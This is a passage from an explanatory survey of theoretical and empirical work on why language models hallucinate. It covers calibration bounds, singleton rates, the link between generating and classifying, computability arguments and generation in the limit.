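The third term matters when there are fewer false statements. With only 1,000 false statements for each true one, the term is 0.30, and the bound is negative and therefore useless. Accepting a 10% chance of failure instead of 1% reduces the third term to 0.03 and the last to 0.005, which raises the bound to 0.165.

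Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, consider both error terms negligible for realistic amounts of data. But they warn against treating the bound as an equation for the actual hallucination rate, because the effects of singletons and miscalibration varied greatly between models and datasets in their experiments.

The bound also limits how well calibrated a model can be if it never states a falsehood. In the example with one million statements, such a model must have a miscalibration of at least 0.1935. Kalai and Vempala therefore do not claim that hallucination is inevitable. They expect post-training to reduce it but make calibration worse.

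### Why the bound holds

In the theorem's setup, a world is drawn first, and training data are then drawn from it. The proof reverses this order by drawing the training data first and then a world from among those that could have produced them, which gives the same overall probabilities. In this order, the model's probabilities are fixed before the truth of the unseen statements is determined, so they cannot depend on which of those statements are true.

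The missing mass is the total frequency in the source of the unseen statements. By the Good–Turing result, it is at least the singleton rate minus the last error term.

The next step replaces each statement's frequency with the average frequency in its group. If a group contains both seen and unseen statements, this can shift some probability from the unseen to the seen ones. For example, suppose a group contains 2 seen and 98 unseen statements, and the unseen ones have a total frequency of 0.1. After averaging, the unseen ones have 98% of the group's total. That total is at least 0.1, so they keep at least 0.098 and lose at most 0.002.

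A group with many seen statements and only a few unseen ones could lose a larger share. But regularity spreads the missing mass evenly over unseen statements in expectation, so such a group has very little of it to lose. The expected loss over all groups is at most e^(−s).

For any set of statements, the model's probability differs from the one given by the group averages by at most the miscalibration. The model therefore gives unseen statements a probability of at least the missing mass minus both the loss from averaging and the miscalibration.

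Some of these unseen statements are true, so their probability has to be subtracted. Each unseen statement has the same chance of being true, at most e^(−s). The expected probability the model gives to the true ones is therefore at most e^(−s), however it divides its probability among the unseen statements. The rest of its probability for unseen statements goes to falsehoods.

Together, the two losses have an expected value of at most 2e^(−s). The proof uses Markov's inequality to turn this into a bound that holds with high probability. By that inequality, a nonnegative quantity has at most a 1 in 150 chance of reaching 150 times its average. For δ = 0.01, the losses are therefore below 300e^(−s), the third term, except with probability at most 1/150. The Good–Turing step fails with probability at most 1/300, so the total chance of failure is at most 0.01.

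The argument doesn't depend on transformers or on generating text one token at a time. It also explains why older, much weaker models were less known for hallucinating. Trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two, are calibrated over tokens, but they mostly produce gibberish rather than plausible statements.

### A calibrated model that reaches the bound

Kalai and Vempala show that their lower bound on the hallucination rate cannot be raised much in general. They construct an artificial model that is almost calibrated and hallucinates no more often than the singleton rate. The model memorises all the training statements. It spreads a total probability equal to the singleton rate evenly over all unseen statements, and the rest evenly over all seen ones.

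If 200,000 of one million training statements appear only once, the unseen statements get a total probability of 0.20. If all of them are false, the hallucination rate is 20%. The miscalibration is at most the error in the Good–Turing estimate, which is below 0.0074 with 99% probability.

Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that this is a poor language model. Suppose the other 800,000 training statements are repetitions of 100,000 facts. The model has then seen 300,000 different facts and produces each equally often. Two thirds of these facts are singletons, so singletons account for 53% of its output, although they made up only 20% of the training data.

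The construction shows that a calibrated model can hallucinate at a rate as low as about the singleton rate, but it does not limit how often other calibrated models hallucinate. For example, a model that gives every plausible statement the same probability is also calibrated, but it is almost always wrong when there are a million falsehoods for each truth.

### Which facts the theorem covers

The bound applies separately to different types of fact, with slightly larger error terms. For example, if half of all posts about people's lunches report a fact that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes.

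References to books and articles usually appear in several places. Even a paper that nobody cites is usually listed on its authors' websites, in their CVs and in several indexes. In the 2024 conference talk *When calibration goes awry*, Kalai pointed out that the Good–Turing estimate is therefore small for references, although models are notorious for inventing them. The theorem does not explain these inventions. One possible cause is limited capacity, since a network has to store many other facts in the same parameters.

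Many facts may appear only once even in a corpus drawn from the entire web, because developers remove duplicate documents and much of the web consists of unremarkable details, such as the minutes of public meetings. Kalai and Vempala also note that in many natural collections, the fraction of distinct items that appear exactly once stays constant as the collection grows.

### Does pretraining produce this kind of calibration?

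The theorem applies to real base models only if they are roughly calibrated over statements. Minimizing the pretraining loss encourages calibration, but a low loss does not guarantee it. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a model that writes the single word "yay" 99% of the time and behaves like an ordinary model the other 1% of the time. It hallucinates in less than 1% of its output. Its loss exceeds the ordinary model's by at most the logarithm of 100, or 6.6 bits per document, which is a small difference for a long document.

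The "yay" model is badly miscalibrated, so it does not contradict the theorem. Training also seems unlikely to produce it, because writing "yay" less often would lower its loss. But the model shows that the theorem must assume calibration and cannot rely on low loss alone.

Measuring this kind of calibration in a large model may be computationally infeasible, since it would require adding up the model's probabilities for every possible wording of each fact. Kalai and Vempala regard GPT-4's loss of calibration after post-training as consistent with a trade-off between calibration and hallucination. But, as they note, that comparison used a multiple-choice test, so it is weak evidence for the theorem, which defines calibration in terms of how often statements occur in text.

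The theorem rules out a model that reproduces the frequencies of arbitrary facts in text, as the theorem's definition of calibration requires, and almost never states a falsehood. It still allows a model that answers only when it is very likely to be right, and whose probabilities of being right are perfectly accurate.

### Prompts, abstention and inference

The theorem describes a model that writes without a prompt. Kalai and Vempala note that a fixed opening such as "Document:" would make no difference. Real prompts, however, can raise or lower the hallucination rate. If the prompt already contains the relevant facts, the model does not need to invent any. A prompt that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named" may have no true continuation.

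A model can abstain in this framework, but abstaining conflicts with calibration. A document containing none of the statements counts as true, so a model that wrote only such documents would never hallucinate. But source texts rarely contain admissions of ignorance. If inventions made up 20% of a model's output and it replaced them all with "I have no idea", it would produce that phrase far too often and have a miscalibration of about 0.20. Kalai and colleagues later extended the analysis to models that receive prompts and can abstain.

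Regularity also excludes inferring one fact from another. If Alexa eats the same lunch every Tuesday, a model can learn the habit and correctly predict lunches it has not read about. Even without habits, one fact can rule out others, since a person eats only one lunch a day. Kalai and Vempala allow for this with a factor r, which caps the probability of the most likely unseen statement at r times the average, and they multiply the third term by r.

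For example, suppose there are 100 possible foods and 100 possible places, so each lunch has 10,000 possible descriptions and only one is true. If the training data record half of all lunches, the other descriptions of those lunches must be false. A description of an unrecorded lunch is then about twice as likely to be true as the average unseen description, so r is about 2. The third term is 3 × 2 × 0.0001/0.01 = 0.06, so the bound is still useful if the singleton rate is 0.20. If many people ate predictably, r could become so large that the bound would be uninformative.

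Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, object that the regularity assumption almost rules out discovery. If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and falsehoods vastly outnumber truths, then nearly every new statement a model makes is false. But in science, existing knowledge makes some untested hypotheses much more plausible than others.

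They therefore assume a "frontier" of unseen statements, each with a probability of being true between two limits, α and β. Regularity applies only to unseen statements outside the frontier. For every false statement that a model takes from the frontier, it should produce between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β) true ones. With limits of 0.2 and 0.5, it should produce between one and four true statements for every four false ones.

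The singleton rate also limits how much a model can discover. Uzunoglu and colleagues prove that, for a calibrated model, the expected share of output that is both new and true is at most about β times the singleton rate, if the model does not give frontier statements the same probabilities as seen ones. With a singleton rate of 0.20 and a β of 0.5, the limit is about 10% of output. The singleton rate indicates how much new material a calibrated model will produce, and the structure of the subject determines how much of that material is true.

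### Truth as membership in the source

The framework has no separate notion of truth. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, illustrate this with a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia. Every statement in Wikipedia counts as a fact, and any other statement the model produces is a hallucination. A true statement missing from Wikipedia therefore counts as a hallucination, while an error in an article counts as a fact.

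This reference differs from the training data. If a statement is in Wikipedia but not in the training data, a model that produces it by chance has not hallucinated. The framework also ignores changes over time, so Tokyo would still count as the latest Olympic host for as long as the source lists it as such.

Kalai and Vempala say their results do not depend on this simplification, because the world could specify the true statements separately. Errors in the training data would then be another source of false output. Kalai and Vempala leave these errors out to show that falsehoods arise even from perfect data.

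### Innovation: what makes falsehoods unavoidable

Das and Srivastava used the same framework to test whether a model could avoid hallucinating just by being badly calibrated, as the bound's subtraction of miscalibration might suggest. Their key quantity is the innovation rate, the total probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data.

A model that hallucinates must innovate, meaning that it gives some probability to unseen statements, because all the training statements are true. A model that innovates will nearly always hallucinate, too. Let K be the largest possible number of true statements and |U| the number of unseen statements. By regularity, each unseen statement is true with probability at most K/|U|. If this ratio is one in a million, a model that innovates has a nonzero hallucination rate with probability at least 0.999999. Das and Srivastava therefore call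 innovation an "almost characterization" of hallucination.

They also prove a bound on the rate. Given the training data, with probability at least 1 − δ,

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(δ|U|)).

With the same ratio and δ = 0.01, the factor in brackets is 0.9999, so almost everything new is false. The formula doesn't include calibration or the size of the training set. The table compares both bounds for four models with a missing mass of 0.20. Any miscalibration is assumed to come only from giving unseen statements too much or too little total probability.

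| Model | Innovation rate | Miscalibration | Bound from Kalai and Vempala | Bound from Das and Srivastava |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.20 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Invents too little | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Invents too much | 0.50 | 0.30 | None | 0.50 |
| Only repeats training data | 0 | 0.20 | None | 0 |

Giving up calibration reduces hallucination only if the model generates fewer new statements as a result. The model that generates too many is the least calibrated of the four and has the highest hallucination rate. Half of its output is false, but the Kalai–Vempala bound is negative here and so doesn't constrain the hallucination rate.

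A model avoids falsehoods entirely only if it never goes beyond its training data. For arbitrary facts, this restriction rules out almost no true statements, since nearly every new statement would be false. But a model restricted this way on all subjects could not solve a new sum or propose a new hypothesis. The restriction must apply to facts rather than sentences, because a model that rewords a known fact has not invented anything.

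Das and Srivastava also tested the idea on n-gram models, which predict each word from a few preceding ones. They trained the models on 2,350 short customer reviews and measured how many generated texts were not in the training data. A human and four language models then judged whether each text could be a review. The share they rejected closely followed the innovation rate. But this is weak evidence about hallucination in modern models, because the judges assessed whether a text looked like a review, not whether it was true.

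### Would more data help?

One version of the Kalai–Vempala bound assumes that unseen statements are equally likely to be true, but not that they have the same expected frequency. Dropping this second half of the regularity assumption multiplies the third error term by n, the number of training statements. For one million training statements and δ = 0.01, keeping that term below 0.01 would take 30 billion false statements for each true one. As n grows further, the bound eventually becomes useless, but this does not show that a large enough training set would stop a model from inventing facts.

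Das and Srivastava show that this is a weakness of the bound and does not mean that hallucination disappears. Their own bound needs only the weaker assumption and does not change with n, so nearly all the arbitrary facts a model adds are false, however much data it was trained on. They also derive a bound from the missing mass under the same assumption, but it divides that mass by K + 1. With a million true statements, a missing mass of 0.20 would guarantee a hallucination rate of only about 0.0000002. This second bound therefore shows that some hallucination remains, but not that it is common.

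More data can still help by covering unseen facts, which lowers the missing mass. How much it helps depends on how the facts are distributed. If a source contains 300,000 equally common facts, one million training statements leave a missing mass of about 3.6%, and three million reduce it to less than 0.01%. If the source has a long tail of rare facts, each new batch of text brings many new singletons, and the missing mass falls much more slowly.

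A lower missing mass reduces hallucination only if the model also generates unseen statements less often. A calibrated model does, because the probability it gives to unseen statements roughly follows the missing mass, but a miscalibrated one might not. The same applies to systems that retrieve documents before answering. Das and Srivastava suggest treating those documents as part of the training data. The documents enlarge the set of seen statements, but the system can still generate statements outside it.

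## Why generating is harder than judging: errors derived from classification

The Kalai–Vempala theorem concerns facts that no rule can predict, generated by a model without a prompt. Base models also miscount letters, fail at hard computations and repeat popular myths. Kalai and colleagues proved a theorem that covers several kinds of error by relating writing a valid response to the simpler task of judging whether a given response is valid. Under this theorem, a calibrated model must generate errors at a certain minimum rate if its probabilities do not separate valid statements from errors.

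### Turning a model into a classifier

Let V be the set of plausible statements that are valid and E the set of plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues define a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items come from V, drawn as often as they occur in the source text, and the other half come from E, with every error equally likely. A classifier labels each item as valid or invalid, so random labels would be wrong half the time.

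Any language model can serve as a classifier. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. With 1,000 plausible errors, the threshold is 0.001. For every model,

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − calibration gap.

The error rate is the total probability the model gives to errors when it generates text. The calibration gap is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and those statements' share of the source text.

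The theorem assumes a finite set of plausible statements and training data from a source without errors. Such data cannot support a false statement, so the bound holds whether "hallucination" means a false claim about the world or a claim that the training data do not support.

The proof treats accepted and rejected statements separately. Each error that the classifier accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, and the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|. Accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's misclassification rate.

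The classifier's other mistakes are valid statements that it rejects. Valid statements make up half of the test, so doubling the misclassification rate from these mistakes gives the rejected statements' share of the source text. The model's total probability for rejected statements is at least that share minus the calibration gap. Only a little of this probability, at most |V|/|E|, can belong to valid statements, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest belongs to errors. Adding the results for accepted and rejected statements gives the theorem.

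Suppose there are 1,000 plausible errors and ten valid statements, including "I don't know", and each valid statement makes up 10% of the source. A model has learned eight of the ten. It gives each of these a probability of 0.1 and spreads the remaining 0.2 evenly over the other 1,002 statements, which get about 0.0002 each. The classifier rejects all the errors, but it also rejects the two valid statements that the model has not learned. These two make up a fifth of the valid half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 0.10. The bound is 0.20 − 0.01 − 0, or 0.19, and the model's actual error rate is just under 0.20.

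The table applies the theorem to this model and five others. In their lecture notes *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) run a similar check on models that never make an error.

| Model | Misclassification rate | Calibration gap | Lower bound | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has learned eight valid statements, spreads the rest evenly | 0.10 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
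| Gives all 1,010 statements the same probability | 0.50 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Matches the source exactly | 0 | 0 | None | 0 |
| Always writes "I don't know" | 0.45 | 0.90 | None | 0 |
| Only repeats eight valid statements | 0.10 | 0.20 | None | 0 |
| Gives one myth 0.30 and each valid statement 0.07 | 0.0005 | 0 | None | 0.30 |

The model that always abstains and the one that only repeats are poor classifiers, and they avoid errors only because they are miscalibrated. The model with the myth shows that the bound works in one direction. The test draws all errors with equal probability, so this myth is just one of 1,000, and classifying it as valid barely changes the misclassification rate. A model can therefore do very well on Is-It-Valid and still produce a falsehood in 30% of its outputs.

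### Why training reduces the calibration gap

The theorem matters for base models only if their calibration gap is small. Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect this, similar to the argument about semantic calibration. Let a be the model's total probability for the statements it accepts, and b their share of the source text. Suppose we multiply the probability of each accepted statement by 1 + α and then rescale all probabilities so that they add up to 1. The average cross-entropy loss changes by

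ln(1 + αa) − b ln(1 + α).

At α = 0, the slope of this expression is a − b, and its absolute value is the calibration gap. If the gap is not zero, a small change in α in the right direction lowers the loss. For example, if a is 0.7 and b is 0.8, the slope is −0.1, so raising the probability of accepted statements helps. Multiplying their probabilities by 1.71 and renormalizing brings their total to 0.8 and lowers the loss by 0.026 nats. At a local minimum of the loss, no such improvement is possible, provided the network is flexible enough to make the adjustment.

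This condition is much weaker than the calibration measured in multiple-choice tests, because it concerns a single threshold. An auditor could estimate the gap by comparing the share of source-text samples whose probability is above the threshold with the share of model outputs above it. Kalai and colleagues instead cite GPT-4's multiple-choice results, but this evidence is as indirect here as it was for the earlier theorem.

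### The birthday case

Kalai and colleagues extend the theorem to prompts, each with its own valid and wrong responses. The ratio |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. If a prompt asks for a birthday in a fixed format, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio is 2/364, or about 0.0055.

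The theorem relates two error rates, so a separate argument is needed to show how often the classifier fails. For birthdays, Kalai and colleagues assume that each person's date is an independent random draw with all dates equally likely. They also assume that the training prompts come from the same distribution as those the model later receives, and that each fact has only one wording.

If someone's birthday is missing from the training data, the model's probabilities cannot depend on it. Suppose the classifier accepts k of the 365 dates for this person. The chance that it rejects the right date is (365 − k)/365, and the chance that it accepts a randomly chosen wrong date is k/365. Half of the test items are right dates and half are wrong dates, so the classifier is wrong half the time for any k. Doubling this gives a minimum error rate of 1 for questions like this one. The minimum error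 rate over all questions is therefore about the share whose answers are missing from the training data, which the singleton rate estimates.

Here, the singleton rate is the number of people whose birthday the training data give exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. Responses of "I don't know" do not count as giving a birthday. For any training algorithm, with a probability of at least 99%,

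error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − calibration gap.

Suppose the singleton rate is 0.2 and the calibration gap is 0. Below roughly 330,000 training examples, the bound is negative. With a million examples, the sample-size term is 0.118 and the bound is about 0.08. With a billion examples, the term is 0.005 and the bound is about 0.19. A calibration gap of 0.05 would lower the bound at a billion examples to 0.14.

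As with the earlier theorem, a calibrated model that memorises the training data and spreads its remaining guesses evenly comes close to this limit. Here the model also abstains as often as the source does. With a billion examples, its error rate is at most about 0.20 with 99% probability, so the lowest error rate that can be guaranteed for a calibrated model in this case is between 0.19 and 0.20.

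The earlier Kalai–Vempala bound has a smaller term for sample size, but it requires far more falsehoods per truth. With 364 wrong dates for each right one and the same 99% guarantee, its third error term would be 3/(364 × 0.01), or 0.82, which would make the bound useless. The new theorem covers the birthday case and also handles prompts and abstention. However, abstaining more often than the source still widens the calibration gap.

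### Other causes of error

Birthdays are hard to classify because they follow no pattern. Learning theory measures this difficulty by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of items that a family of rules can label in every possible way. For birthdays, the dimension grows with the number of people, since one person's birthday cannot be inferred from another's. Spelling and grammar have compact rules, so a model can learn them from far fewer examples.

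A model may also be unable to represent a pattern that exists. Suppose every model of some design, at every threshold, misclassifies at least 20% of the items. By the theorem, each of these models generates errors at a rate of at least 40% minus the usual ratio and calibration gap. More data would not help, because the limit comes from the design.

For prompts with exactly one valid response and at least C possible responses, Kalai and colleagues prove a simpler bound without a calibration gap. The error rate is at least 2(1 − 1/C) times the lowest misclassification rate that the design allows. To prove this, they pick the threshold at random between 0 and 1, so the classifier accepts each response with the same probability that the model assigns to it. The average misclassification rate is then at most the error rate times C/(2(C − 1)), and at least one threshold does no worse than the average.

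The paper applies this bound to trigram models. One prompt is "She lost it and was completely out of", and the other replaces "She" with "He". The possible endings are "her mind" and "his mind". A trigram model predicts from only the last two words, "out of", so it must give "her mind" the same probability q after both prompts. It is wrong with probability 1 − q after "She" and q after "He", which averages 1/2. This matches the bound, since C is 2 and no threshold can get the misclassification rate below 1/2.

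Kalai and colleagues attribute some errors of modern models to the same cause. They asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, not as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled out the word and counted one D. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, their answers differ because of the models and not because of missing facts.

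Some tasks are too hard for any efficient algorithm. Kalai and colleagues consider prompts that ask for the decryption of a message, with training data that always give the right answer. Unlike a birthday, the answer follows a precise rule, but if the encryption is secure, examples do not make the rule easier to find. No efficient classifier without the key can then do much better than chance at telling right decryptions from wrong ones. If there are a million possible messages and the model's misclassification rate is 0.49, its rate of wrong decryptions is at least 98% minus the calibration gap.

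Two other causes of error fall outside the theorem's assumptions. Prompts may differ from those in the training data, as when a model is asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. The training data may also contain falsehoods, which a base model can learn to repeat. Kalai and colleagues expect both causes to raise the error rate, but give no theorem for either. Post-training already reduces some of the repeated falsehoods, such as common misconceptions.

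### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They imagine a system with a database of answers and a calculator, which can name the chemical symbol for gold, add 3 and 8, and reply "I don't know" to everything outside its range. It would never hallucinate, but it would have a large calibration gap. However, the theorem depends on calibration, not on the stage of training, so a post-trained model with a small gap is subject to the same bound. In a talk on this work, co-author Santosh Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero, although most current tests reward guessing.

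In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) had used computability theory to reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They treat a language model as a computable function, one that a program can calculate in finite time for every input. They also treat the truth as a function, with one correct output for each input. They say a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gives a wrong output for at least one input.

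Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method Georg Cantor introduced to compare infinite sets. They list all the models, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and separately list all the possible questions. They then choose the true answer to each question so that certain models get it wrong. The table shows the start of such a construction.

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
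|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Model 1 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| Model 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Truth | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The correct answer to question 0 differs from model 0's answer, the correct answer to question 1 differs from the answers of models 0 and 1, and the correct answer to question 2 differs from the answers of models 0, 1 and 2. If this pattern continues forever, each model in the list is wrong about the question with its own number and every later question, and so about infinitely many questions. This remains true after more training, which only turns one model in the list into another.

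This works for any list that a program can produce, such as a list of all models that run within a given time limit. No program can list all computable functions that always give an output, so to cover models in general, Xu and colleagues construct a separate ground truth for each model. They conclude that any language model used as a general problem solver will hallucinate.

The argument is weakest when it moves from this formal world to real questions. The proof shows that for any given model there is a set of correct answers that the model fails to match, but it constructs this set from the model's own answers, and the set need not resemble anything that people ask about. Xu and colleagues also give more natural examples, such as listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. This takes at least 2ⁿ steps, so a model whose running time grows only as a power of n must fail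 once n is large enough. But this is a limit on computation and does not explain why a model gets someone's birthday wrong. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their argument does not account for errors on problems within a model's computational abilities, and that the theorem does not apply to systems that get information about the correct answers from external sources, such as databases.

Another point of disagreement is how to count abstention. If "I don't know" were always an acceptable output, a model that wrote nothing else would never be wrong, however the correct answers were chosen. Xu and colleagues accept this and limit their claim to models that eventually answer some question outside their training data. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) objects that a model can still avoid hallucinating on the adversarial questions by saying that it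 cannot solve them. It attributes the problem to generalisation, because what a model has learned is never guaranteed to hold in new cases.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it by constructing a single truth on which every computable model is wrong infinitely often. But they point out that infinitely many errors can have a tiny total probability. If users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time and so on, a model that fails on every question after the twentieth is wrong about one time in a million.

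They then prove that, for any truth and any distribution of questions, enough training data can bring the probability of hallucination below any chosen level, with any desired degree of confidence. The training examples must be independent draws from the same distribution as the later questions, and their answers must be acceptable. The proof uses an algorithm that memorises every training question with its answer and returns an empty string for anything new. This works because very long questions are rare, and a large enough training set includes nearly all the shorter ones likely to be asked.

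The amount of data required can be enormous. With an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of up to 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the structure of language, the data any algorithm needs grows exponentially with string length in the worst case. They do not recommend memorisation in practice or claim that real models need so much data. Their results show that infinitely many errors need not mean frequent errors, but they give no reason to expect a low error rate from an actual training set.

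Suzuki and colleagues describe the Kalai–Vempala theorem as a result about training data that differ in distribution from the real world, but the theorem assumes that both come from the same distribution. The two results are compatible because the missing mass tends to zero as a sample from a fixed distribution grows, and so does the error rate that calibration requires.

### Generating in the limit

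Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, study generation without probabilities. A "language" in their model is an infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences. An adversary secretly picks one language from a list of candidates and reveals its strings one at a time, so that every string eventually appears. After each new example, an algorithm must produce a string that has not yet appeared. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its strings belong to the chosen language. The algorithm gets no feedback on its outputs, but it can check whether a given string belongs to a given candidate language.

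In the 1960s, Mark Gold studied a harder version in which the algorithm has to name the language. He showed that this is impossible for many lists of candidates, and Dana Angluin later characterised the lists for which it is possible. Suppose the candidates are the set of all integers and, for each integer n, the set of all integers from n upwards. The adversary lists −1, 0, 1, 2 and so on until the algorithm guesses "all integers from −1 upwards", which it must eventually do in case that is the answer. The adversary then lists −2 and continues upwards until the algorithm revises its guess, then lists −3, and so on. The true language is the set of all integers, but the algorithm never settles on it. To generate correctly, the algorithm only has to produce an integer larger than any listed so far, because that integer belongs to every candidate that contains the listed ones.

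Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that generation is possible for every countable list of candidate languages, meaning one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Picking the first candidate that fits the examples is not enough. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) explain in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that this candidate may contain the whole true language plus other strings, so no example will ever rule it out. If the true language is the even numbers, an algorithm whose first candidate is all integers could produce odd numbers forever.

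The solution is to keep a sequence of candidates that fit the examples, each contained in the ones before it. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) explains that after n examples, the algorithm generates from the last candidate in the sequence whose number in the original list is at most n. Once enough examples have appeared, the true language is in the sequence and every later candidate is a subset of it. The generated strings therefore belong to the true language, even though the algorithm never identifies which candidate that is.

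This result does not contradict the theorem that links generation to classification. A calibrated model has to match the source text closely enough to keep its calibration gap small, while an algorithm in the Kleinberg–Mullainathan model can restrict itself to a small part of the true language. In the integer example, it never needs to produce a negative number. The algorithm's guarantee also applies only after some finite number of examples, and for infinite lists nobody can say in advance how many.

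### The trade-off between errors and breadth

An algorithm that produces too many kinds of strings risks errors, while one that produces too few may leave out most of the language, a failure that researchers on generative models call mode collapse. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) recounts that Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether this trade-off is unavoidable. Kalavasis and colleagues showed that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce invalid strings or fail to cover the full range of valid ones. Intuitively, an algorithm that covered exactly the true language would come close to identifying it, which Gold and Angluin had shown to be impossible in many cases.

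Partial breadth is easier. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, cite a result by Kleinberg and Wei that, for any countable list of languages, an algorithm can eventually stop making errors and still produce at least half of the true language. This share is measured over the language's first n strings, in some fixed order, as n grows. No algorithm can guarantee more, because it is not allowed to repeat the adversary's examples, which can make up the other half of the language.

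Panigrahi and colleagues then let an algorithm make errors forever, but limit its error rate, which is the long-run share of steps with an invalid output. Even an error rate of zero allows infinitely many errors. If an algorithm errs only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it makes 20 errors in the first million steps, and the share of errors shrinks toward zero. They construct a collection of languages that an algorithm can generate with an error rate of zero, but not with a finite number of errors. For every rate above zero, they also construct a collection that an algorithm can generate at that error rate but no lower. For another collection, the adversary can prevent any given algorithm from ever producing a correct string.

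All these collections are uncountable, because Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm makes only finitely many errors on any countable collection. Computer programs are countable, so the languages they can recognise are too. The new results therefore set no minimum error rate for a model whose possible languages can all be recognised by programs.

Allowing more errors does not always let an algorithm generate more of a language. Panigrahi and colleagues describe a collection of languages for which an algorithm can eventually stop making errors, but only by producing a vanishing share of the language. No algorithm can guarantee a larger share for this collection, however many errors it makes.

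Even when an algorithm's error rate per step is low, a large share of its distinct strings can be false, because it may repeat correct ones. Suppose it writes one correct string nine times, then a false string once, and repeats this pattern with new strings each time. Only 10% of its steps are errors, but half of its distinct strings are false. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore also study algorithms that are not allowed to repeat a string. They again find that, for every error rate above zero, there is a collection that an algorithm can generate at that rate but no lower.

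## Do rare facts predict errors? Tests on trained models

The Kalai–Vempala theorem implies that a calibrated model that writes freely about arbitrary facts states falsehoods at about the singleton rate or higher. To test this on a trained model, researchers need to know how often each fact appeared in its training data. They can estimate these counts for an existing corpus or build a training set with counts they choose.

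### Counting documents in real corpora

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, searched five text collections, including the training data of two families of open models, GPT-Neo and BLOOM, for documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were about ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

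Questions about rare facts do not seem to be harder in themselves, since people who could read the relevant background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without any document relevant to a sample of trivia questions, which removed about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had lost many documents, which suggests that training on those documents had made the model more accurate. Both versions did badly on questions with few relevant documents.

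Most of these errors differ from those in the theorem, whose bound comes from facts missing from the training data. Kandpal and colleagues discarded every question without a relevant document. For a question with ten such documents, the training data very probably contained the answer, so a model with perfect memory would have got it right. The 25% accuracy at ten documents therefore shows how poorly these models retained rare facts, but provides little evidence about the missing mass.

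### Training sets with a chosen singleton rate

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns controlled how often facts appeared by building the source of the training data themselves. They took true records from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They copied each record a random number of times and drew 10,000 training statements from the enlarged collection.

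The number of copies followed a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of getting more than x copies is about x^(−γ). About 10% of records get more than ten copies when γ = 1, but only about 0.1% do when γ = 3. Raising γ therefore makes the counts more even and increases the singleton rate.

Miao and Kearns trained bigram models, which predict each item in a record from the item before it, and had each model generate 10,000 records. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false records rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%.

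If the models had stayed calibrated, the theorem would require a hallucination rate close to 100% at the highest singleton rates, but miscalibration rose along with the singleton rate. With 10,000 training statements, a singleton rate of 1 and a hallucination rate of 0.5, the bound holds at the 99% level only if miscalibration is at least about 0.44.

Miao and Kearns knew each record's frequency in the source, so they could compute miscalibration as the theorem defines it. They sorted the records into bins by the probability the model assigned to each, with the lower edge of each bin at 90% of its upper edge.

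For real data, where nobody knows the source frequencies, they propose replacing miscalibration with a substitute based on the training data. Let p be the share of training statements in a bin and g the model's total probability for that bin. The bound then subtracts both √(D/2) and a term for sampling error, where D is the sum of p ln(p/g) over all bins. For example, if two bins have training shares of 0.8 and 0.2 and model totals of 0.9 and 0.1, D is 0.044 and √(D/2) is 0.15.

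In the film experiments, D closely tracked the true miscalibration. But using D in its place gives a wrong bound for a model that only repeats its training data in the right proportions. Such a model matches the training shares in every bin, so D is 0 and the bound implies a hallucination rate of at least about the singleton rate, even though the model never states a falsehood. The original measure avoids this problem because it includes the source's unseen statements.

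### Is it the singletons?

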